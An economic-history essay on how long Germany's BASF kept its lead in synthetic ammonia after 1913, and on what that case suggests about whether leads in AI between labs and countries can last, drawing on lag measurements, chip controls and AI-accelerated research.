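The United States, France, Italy, Japan and Britain all started producing synthetic ammonia within 28 months of one another, probably because the work behind their plants dates largely from the same few years. Between June 1916 and May 1918, the American, British and Japanese governments, Claude and Casale all started work on nitrogen or ammonia. The five countries reached production in such different ways that their methods can hardly explain the similar timing.

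Buying a design was by far the quickest way for a company to start making ammonia. Nichitsu made its first ammonia 22 months after it bought Casale's licence, and DSM was selling fertilizer less than two and a half years after construction began. Claude and Casale each took about five years from first patent to commercial output. General Chemical took nine, counting from the 1912 New York congress where BASF presented Haber's method. Japan's state laboratory opened almost 13 years before a factory used its process. Companies could buy a design, however, only after someone outside BASF had developed one to sell.

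### Three measures of the lead

| Lead measured | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From Oppau's opening (September 1913) to the first foreign commercial output | August 1921 | 7 years 11 months |
| From the Armistice (November 1918) to the first foreign commercial output | August 1921 | 2 years 9 months |
| From Oppau's opening until foreign output overtook Germany's | Between about 1930 and 1934 | About 17 to 21 years |

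The Syracuse plant is an early end point for Germany's lead, since it was largely an experiment and made only 9 tons a day. No foreign plant matched Oppau's initial output of 20 tons a day until about 1924 or 1925, so by that stricter test the lead lasted about 11 years.

The war both hindered and helped Germany's competitors during the eight years between the Oppau and Syracuse plants. Oppau had been running for only 11 months when the war began, and for the next four years Allied companies could not visit it, hire its staff or negotiate for a licence. But the war also gave governments a reason to pay for research. According to Travis, General Chemical's chemists, led by Frederick de Jahn, built a small pilot plant in 1915–16, before the United States entered the war. In peacetime, the company might have had a commercial unit by 1918, though probably with the same catalyst trouble that the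 government's plant at Sheffield later had.

BASF could exploit its monopoly in peacetime only from the Armistice until the Syracuse plant opened. Catching up had taken longer than that, because General Chemical had already been working on ammonia for six years when the war ended. The war shortened BASF's peacetime monopoly by prompting rivals to start work, leaving them with spare equipment and opening Oppau to Allied inspectors.

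Foreign producers probably did not overtake Germany before 1930, though the exact date is uncertain. In 1926–27 German works made about 398,000 tonnes of nitrogen as synthetic ammonia, and the rest of the world made about 140,000. Plants then under construction, nearly all outside Germany, could add 232,000 tonnes. Even at full output, they would have raised the foreign total to only about 372,000 tonnes, less than Germany was already making.

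By 1934 world output was roughly a million tonnes. I.G. Farben made about 415,000 tonnes a year at the start of the decade and owned 81 per cent of German capacity. If it kept up that output and the other German works used the same share of their capacity, Germany was still making about 510,000 tonnes, or half the world total. I.G. Farben probably made less than that during the Depression, in which case foreign producers together were already making more than Germany. The war prolonged Germany's lead in output because the German state had helped to pay for Leuna, and foreign companies then needed years to build that much capacity with their own money.

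### Patents without know-how

The Allies had seized many of BASF's patents or could license them, so patents did little to keep competitors out after the war. They were also of little help in building a plant. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, measured what American inventors gained from the seizures in organic chemistry, a related field.

During the war the US government confiscated more than 4,500 enemy-owned chemical patents. From 1919 to 1926, 326 American firms took licences on 727 of them. Moser and Voena sorted 128,953 US patents, granted between 1875 and 1939, into 7,248 narrow fields. American firms had licensed at least one enemy patent in 336 of these. The study compares how the yearly number of patents by American inventors changed in the two groups:

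effect = (change in licensed fields) − (change in other fields)

Subtracting the second change removes influences that affected the whole industry, such as tariffs and better scientific training. The licensed fields each gained an extra 0.151 patents a year, an increase of nearly 25 per cent over the average field's 0.619. Moser and Voena report an overall increase of 20 per cent.

Firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, Moser and Voena looked at French inventors, who could not take the licences, and found no similar increase in their American patents. They also repeated the analysis using every patent available for licensing, whether or not a firm had licensed it. One version gave a slightly smaller effect and another a somewhat larger one.

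The Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, a summary of later research, counts 1,246 licensed patents, more than Moser and Voena did. If some of the additional licences were in fields that Moser and Voena treated as unlicensed, the true effect of licensing was larger than they found.

The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. Moser and Voena suggest that firms first had to learn by making the products. Their results for Du Pont support this, since the company's own licences raised its patenting about four times as much as licences held by other firms did. A court case in 1923 showed that patents alone could be insufficient. Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make a gout drug from the confiscated German patents and failed.

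Moser and Voena also note that BASF withheld critical information from its ammonia patent application and that American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process. That length of time is about right, whether measured from the New York congress to Syracuse or from the first licences in 1919 to the large plant at Hopewell. But their statistics cover inventions in organic chemistry, not ammonia factories, and American ammonia companies took licences mainly as legal protection.

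Prices support the same conclusion. The Chemical Foundation, which held the confiscated patents, collected nearly $700,000 in royalties on all its licences. BASF had asked a Japanese consortium to pay more than three times that amount, at the exchange rates of the time, for a single working process.

### Capital, military orders and trained chemists

Capital cost did little to delay the first foreign plants because they were small. Nichitsu began with 5 tons a day. Cost mattered far more to anyone who wanted to compete with Leuna in the fertilizer trade. Capital cost therefore helps explain why Germany kept a large market share, but not why its technical monopoly lasted until 1921.

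Military demand helped most at the research stage. In November 1916 Idros, the company where Casale began, won a contract worth about 4.5 million lire to supply the Italian army with 36,000 heavy shells. Francisci and Travis think the company may have regarded ammonia as somewhat speculative, and the income from the shells presumably made it easier to let Casale pursue it. But military orders for hydrogen also left Idros with too little hydrogen for his pilot plant.

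The plants that ended the monopoly were not primarily military. Syracuse sold ammonia for refrigeration, and Nobeoka made fertilizer. Caro saw a strategic motive behind most of the new factories, which fits Toulouse much better than Syracuse or Nobeoka.

A shortage of trained physical chemists might have prevented a country from developing its own process, but not from buying one. DSM ordered its plant before it employed anyone who understood the process, and Noguchi, who brought Casale's process to Japan, was an electrical engineer. Training in physical chemistry was valuable to inventors. Casale had studied gas reactions under Nernst in Berlin, and he calculated that a higher pressure would give him a much better yield. But Claude, another inventor, was an engineer who had worked on liquid air. The US government's laboratory had 35 to 50 chemists, yet it did not offer its process to companies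 until 1924, when Casale already had a plant running in Japan.

All these rivals also knew that ammonia synthesis worked on an industrial scale, which must have made it easier to raise money for research. Several programmes started within two years of one another, soon after Oppau proved its value in war. But knowing that the process worked was not enough, as the failure at Sheffield shows.

The need for know-how best explains the delay. It explains why Brunner Mond needed nearly five years after its staff had seen Oppau, why companies that bought a tested design progressed much faster, and why Japanese companies that owned BASF's patent never built a plant with it.

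### Did refusing licences shorten the lead?

Travis writes that BASF's ambition to control the world market in nitrogen fertilizer "spawned imitators, and rivalry". Francisci and Travis go further, saying that BASF's refusal to license its process forced others to innovate. But the first rivals had started during the war, and Fauser, whom BASF apparently did turn down, opened his first plant only in 1924, after Germany had lost its technical monopoly.

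If BASF had licensed its process freely from 1919, the monopoly would probably have ended at about the same time. Du Pont, General Chemical and the largest Japanese conglomerates all wanted to work with BASF. Toulouse ordered German equipment in 1927–28 and had a working unit in less than three years. An American or Japanese company that signed a contract late in 1919 might therefore have made ammonia in 1922, a year after production began at Syracuse.

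The refusal affected who supplied the next plants more. Casale sold his first licence to a Japanese company in December 1921, soon after the conglomerates rejected BASF's terms. If German licences had been cheaper, he would have had fewer customers and less money to improve his process.

The policy nonetheless worked for BASF for a few years. Khosla found that most new fertilizer companies in Japan entered the industry only in the late 1920s, when several processes were on sale. The refusal therefore probably protected German exports until about 1926, but it also left the business of selling ammonia plants to other firms.

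BASF might have done better to license its process early in return for shares in the licensees and control over their output, as I.G. Farben later did with Norsk Hydro. But few companies in the Allied countries would have accepted such terms from a German firm in 1919, and BASF would still have had to share its export markets with any that did.

### How fast other technologies spread

Industrial secrets usually leak much faster than BASF's did. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms showing that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the new product or process worked within about a year. At that speed, the details of Oppau would have leaked by September 1914, but the war began in August and closed the usual channels.

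Even after learning how the process worked, Brunner Mond needed another four or five years to catch up, depending on the starting date. Adding one year for the information to leak gives a peacetime lead of roughly five or six years. This estimate is rough because the firms Mansfield studied operated in a different country and period, and BASF could have used its patents to stop a direct copy.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) found much longer delays in the spread of technology between countries. They examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn 2008) put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. It attributed 54 per cent of the variation to differences between technologies and 18 per cent to differences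 between countries.

Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so this method infers the date from the shape of later growth. In simplified form, the equation is

y = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of output or use, t the year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. The last term rises quickly just after adoption and then levels off. Suppose two countries adopt an invention of 1910, one after 10 years and the other after 40. In 1960 the term grows by c/40 a year in the early adopter and by c/10 in the late one, so the late adopter's curve still bends more sharply.

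Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, and found an average lag of 41 years. For fertilizer, which they date to 1910, the average lag was 48 years across 20 countries. The first five countries outside Germany to make synthetic ammonia did so 11 to 13 years after 1910.

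The fertilizer estimate is a poor benchmark for ammonia plants, partly because a country can import fertilizer without making any. The median and ninetieth-percentile lags are also both 51 years, which means that many countries share the same adoption year, 1961. The median adoption year for tractors, which the paper dates to 1892, is also 1961. Countries are unlikely to have adopted both in the same year, so the estimates probably reflect the year the data begin.

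The averages would not settle the matter even with better data, because they cover many countries that had little industry when a technology appeared. BASF, by contrast, lost its technical monopoly as soon as one foreign company succeeded, so Germany's position in ammonia synthesis resembles that of a leader facing only its closest followers.

### What Germany's defeat changed

After its defeat, Germany could not protect its lead as a leading country normally would. Allied officers inspected Oppau, France obtained a promise of German help, and American chemists tested catalyst that visitors had brought home. Brunner Mond, Toulouse and the American laboratory benefited directly. Claude and Casale did not need this help to develop their processes, so the technical monopoly would probably have ended in the 1920s even without an occupation.

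If Germany had not lost the war, BASF's foreign competitors might have had more trouble in court. BASF's main French patents were not due to expire until 1923 and 1924, and a French government adviser thought they already covered Claude's use of high pressure. American patents lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so one granted in 1912 would have run until 1929. In that case, BASF could have sued Allied Chemical over its Syracuse plant or charged it a high price for a licence.

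German firms kept inventing after losing patents. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing in the United States was associated with a 28 per cent increase in invention in Germany. The true effect may have been larger, because wartime needs had concentrated licensing in fields where Germans would otherwise have invented less.

Between 1916 and 1918, rivals had a successful example in Oppau, an urgent need for nitrogen, and in several cases public money. Because these causes arrived together, historians also cannot tell from this one episode how much each mattered.

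Germany's lead in synthetic organic chemicals seems to have lasted much longer than its lead in ammonia synthesis. According to Moser and Voena, German firms received 70 per cent of US patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. Even after the confiscations, they returned to the American market and were patenting there again in the 1920s.

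## What the ammonia case can and cannot say about leads in AI

Many people who work on AI expect a leading country or laboratory to stay ahead for a long time, and some expect its lead to grow. BASF tried hard to protect a valuable lead in ammonia synthesis and failed, which looks like evidence against both expectations. The strength of that evidence depends on whether AI spreads in the same ways that ammonia synthesis did.

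### Who expects a lead in AI to last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", large enough to dominate the world. He argued that if the machine went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, competitors a few months behind would have no time to respond, but that if the change took many years, several projects would probably go through it at about the same time.

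Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", but he did not expect the United States to keep its lead automatically. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that, without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

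In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded with an essay in favour of limiting China's access to advanced chips. He wrote, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that if the limits worked, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones. He called this only a possibility. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was more confident and expected the American lead in AI hardware to become "clear and compounding".

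Others drew the opposite lesson from R1. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* says the conventional wisdom had been that the United States held a decisive advantage because its firms could afford so much computing power. The Biden administration had restricted chip exports to preserve that advantage, but Chinese laboratories seemed to be finding ways to manage with less computing power.

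By late 2026 Anthropic was guarding its methods much as BASF had. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic presumably thought that secrecy could delay its competitors.

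### How far behind the followers are

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. It is also a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, because the leading closed model is American and the leading open-weight model is Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight and closed models on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight release, he measured the time since a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

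The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December. The lag at launch shows no steady trend.

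Other measurements give somewhat longer lags:

| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Index of many tests | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Its own index of many tests | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) | Length of task a model can finish | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
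| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Computer security tests | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | After January 2025 | 4 to 6 months |
| The same study | 8 private tests | After January 2025 | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public tests make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can tune a model to a test they can see, and its questions can end up in the training data. If the same bias affects the other figures, the true lag could be twice as long. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

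Even a lag of ten months is much shorter than the roughly 11 years it took a foreign ammonia plant to match Oppau's opening output. At three or four months, the AI lag is 30 to 40 times shorter. But ammonia had something like an endpoint, because every producer made the same molecule. Once a foreign company could make it reliably, BASF's only remaining advantages were its scale and its costs. AI developers have not reached a comparable endpoint, so by the time followers match a score, the leaders have moved on. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up".

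A leader in AI could therefore stay a few months ahead for years, although competitors would soon match each of its abilities. The measurements are compatible with a lead of this kind, but they do not yet support the idea that the leaders' advantage is growing.

### How the knowledge gets out

Published research helps AI followers more than BASF's patents helped Brunner Mond. Both leave out know-how, but an engineer who guessed a missing detail of the Haber-Bosch process had to forge a converter to test the guess, while an AI researcher can often try an idea on a small model within days. DeepSeek also published a description of how it trained R1, which BASF never did for Oppau. Anthropic's redactions may reflect how easily AI ideas can be tested, since a hint helps a competitor more if they can test it quickly.

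Know-how also spreads when people change jobs. The war kept Allied companies from hiring BASF's staff, but AI researchers change employers freely, at least within the United States. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and its model now leads Raschka's index. Researchers move less freely between the United States and China, so their movement probably shortens a laboratory's lead more than a country's.

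The two industries differ most in what a competitor can learn from the product. BASF could sell ammonium sulphate from Leuna all over the world without revealing anything about the converter, and the closest its competitors came was to analyse catalyst samples from Oppau. With AI, a competitor can collect a model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. Anthropic has taken steps to stop competitors from distilling its Claude models, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. A laboratory can completely prevent distillation of its best model only by not selling it, which means forgoing the income.

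Newcomers could raise enough capital to enter the ammonia industry, but not enough to rival Leuna. Something similar may be happening in AI, where reaching an existing standard takes far less computation than setting a new one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index and used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-eleventh as many. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and the two scores have margins of error of several points, so the comparison is only approximate. By comparison, the cost of an ammonia plant in Japan took a decade to fall by about 60 per cent per ton of capacity.

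Customers also benefit from this. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a widely used index and cost 60 per cent as much.

An AI lead looks stronger than BASF's in terms of control over equipment. Germany did not control the machines its competitors needed, and the German company Linde even supplied the Japanese state laboratory. Advanced AI chips come from far fewer suppliers, and the US government can bar most of them from selling to particular customers. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview quoted by FAI that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the chip bans instead. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that Huawei's 2022 AI chip was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation.

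The controls have leaked. RAND also reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip parts for Huawei. FAI argued in 2025 that the controls had not yet had time to take full effect, because a new generation of chips takes two or three years to reach users. Most of that time has now passed, and the best Chinese open-weight model is still only about three months behind. This counts against the view that chip controls would soon widen the gap between models. It is weaker evidence about the gap in how widely models are used, because a country can match a rival's model and still lack the chips to run it for millions of customers, just as Italy could make ammonia in 1922 without threatening Leuna's sales.

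Open release has no real counterpart in the history of ammonia, where even Casale, the keenest seller, charged for his licences. Anyone with enough chips can download an open model such as Kimi and run it the same day. But AI companies that trail the leaders have a similar motive to Casale's. They have less existing business to protect, so they lose less by giving models away. In September 2026 the four best models on the index Mozilla used were closed, and the next four were open.

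Someone who downloads an open AI model can run and adapt it but would have trouble building its successor. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full details of the training data. A purchased plant has much the same limitation. DSM learned to run its fertilizer works years before it could improve the process.

### Research that speeds itself up

All these comparisons could be irrelevant, because AI models already do part of the work of developing new models, so a leader could use its lead to move faster. Ammonia plants earned money and gave their operators experience, but Bosch's engineers still had to think of each improvement themselves.

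METR found that this is probably happening. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On those figures, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

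These estimates are uncertain. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and readers cannot check the redacted evidence. The acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers. One possible explanation, according to METR, is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent improvement look too fast. METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

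OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they cover research tasks that staff handed over to AI agents, which are models that work through a job by themselves:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
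|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the period. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's staff still complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

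Faster research by the leader does not automatically mean a longer lead. Suppose a follower is four months behind, both sides have been advancing at the same steady pace, and the leader's pace then doubles. The table shows the gap in capability a year later, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Follower's response | Lag in time | Gap in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the old pace | 8 months | 16 months |
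| Doubles its pace four months after the leader | 4 months | 8 months |
| Doubles its pace at the same time | 2 months | 4 months |

In the middle row, the follower stays four months behind, yet the difference between the two sides' models doubles. The difference in what the models can do could therefore be growing even if the published measurements show a constant lag.

The first row allows a rough test. If the original lag is L months and the leader speeds up by a factor a while the follower does not, the lag after t months (once t exceeds L) is

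lag = t − (t − L)/a

Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag of open-weight models at three months. If that was the lag in October 2025 and only the leaders then sped up, it would have grown to about six months by December 2026 at METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup, and to eight months at 1.9. Raschka found a lag of three months, and Epoch's average for 2026 was four. The followers therefore seem to have sped up too, though perhaps by imitating better models rather than by automating their own research. This comparison would miss any advance that the leaders have kept private. It would also understate the gap if the best models are nearing the top scores on the benchmarks, since followers can then approach those scores without becoming equally capable.

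Bostrom's point about timing implies that a laboratory with a lead of three or four months could gain a decisive advantage only if the crucial advance took less time than that. Doubling the pace of progress would be far from enough, because a four-month lead would then amount to at most eight months of progress at the old rate. A much greater acceleration might be enough, but the history of ammonia provides no evidence about how likely that is.

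A leader might also choose to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped in September that the industry would slow down because of growing dangers. If the leader slowed down and the followers did not, the lag would shrink.

### Can followers use the same tools?

A follower can download an AI research assistant that is a few months old or pay for a newer one, instead of inventing its own. In 1919, no one would sell BASF's competitors comparable help from a chemist who already knew how Oppau worked.

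Leading AI companies can refuse to sell. Anthropic will refuse a user it suspects of trying to build a highly capable AI, or switch that user to a weaker model. WIRED reports that the company first planned to do this without telling the user, but changed its mind after researchers protested. BASF's experience suggests that refusal works only while there is no other seller. Interconnects counts about four substantial providers of closed models. If one of them sells what another withholds, or an open-weight model is nearly as good, a refusal mostly sends the customer elsewhere, much as BASF's high price in Japan helped Casale.

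Using the tools on a large scale is expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. A competitor with 100 researchers who each used that much for 250 days a year would spend $60 million a year, which a large technology company could afford but most universities could not. OpenAI pays only the cost of running the agents, so it can afford to use more of them than a customer can.

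AI agents need computing power, so a country short of chips will run fewer agents even if its model is equally good. The case for a durable lead is therefore stronger when the lead rests on computing power than when it rests on secrets. BASF mainly had secrets, and they lasted less than three years once peace returned. Its Leuna plant, which competitors could not match without years of investment, kept Germany ahead for another decade.

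Leading laboratories may also gain an advantage from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback, and that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability. Revenue pays for the next model, as fertilizer sales paid for BASF's work on methanol and petrol. But according to The Rundown AI, one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge over AI agents in ideas. If they do not, an experienced research staff, one of the hardest things for followers to copy, will be worth less.

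### Was ammonia synthesis a general-purpose technology?

In a 1995 paper, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that has uses throughout the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and leads the industries that use it to make their own inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples.

Ammonia synthesis meets only part of this test. It improved a great deal between 1913 and 1930, and cheap ammonia led to new fertilizers and new ways of making nitric acid. But nearly all the ammonia went into fertilizer, explosives, refrigeration and a few chemicals, and textile mills and railways had no use for it.

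High-pressure catalysis, the wider set of skills behind the process, comes closer to being a general-purpose technology, though probably only for chemistry and not for the economy as a whole. BASF also used these skills to make methanol and petrol from coal, and its competitors soon made methanol too. But the method stayed within the chemical industry and oil refining. Other industries bought its products without adopting it or building inventions around it, whereas factories adopted electric motors and rearranged their machines around them.

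AI has much broader uses than ammonia synthesis, since people already use the same models for programming, mathematics, office work and research. This weakens the analogy in two ways. A lead in AI would be worth more than a lead in ammonia because it would affect so many activities, but it would also be harder to turn into national power because so many people would have to change how they work.

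The second point is central to *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding argues that the countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies were those that spread them most widely, which took decades. He disputes the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries. His main example from before the First World War is the United States, which had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and overtook Britain by using machine tools across many industries. Germany was ahead in chemistry at the time, but that lead did not give it the same productivity.

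Machine tools are also a useful precedent for AI that improves AI, because workshops used them to make better machine tools. The first country to master them still lost its lead. But the feedback was slow, because skilled people had to design each new machine.

The ammonia case fits Ding's argument but does not properly test it. Japanese farmers got much of the benefit of synthetic nitrogen from imported sulphate before Japan had a large industry, so a country could gain from the technology without being first. But a government at war needed its own production, and Germany benefited most from its lead in 1917 and 1918, long before slow adoption could have mattered. People who expect AI to give a decisive military advantage are thinking of that kind of situation. Ding's evidence covers decades of economic growth and does not rule out such an advantage.

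Adoption of AI is already uneven. OpenAI reports that the tenth of its business customers who use AI most now generate 8.3 times as much model output per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Output is the amount of text and code the models produce, which may be worth little. Choosing the heaviest users each month guarantees a large ratio, but the increase is harder to dismiss. These firms can all buy the same models, and some are learning to use them much faster than others.
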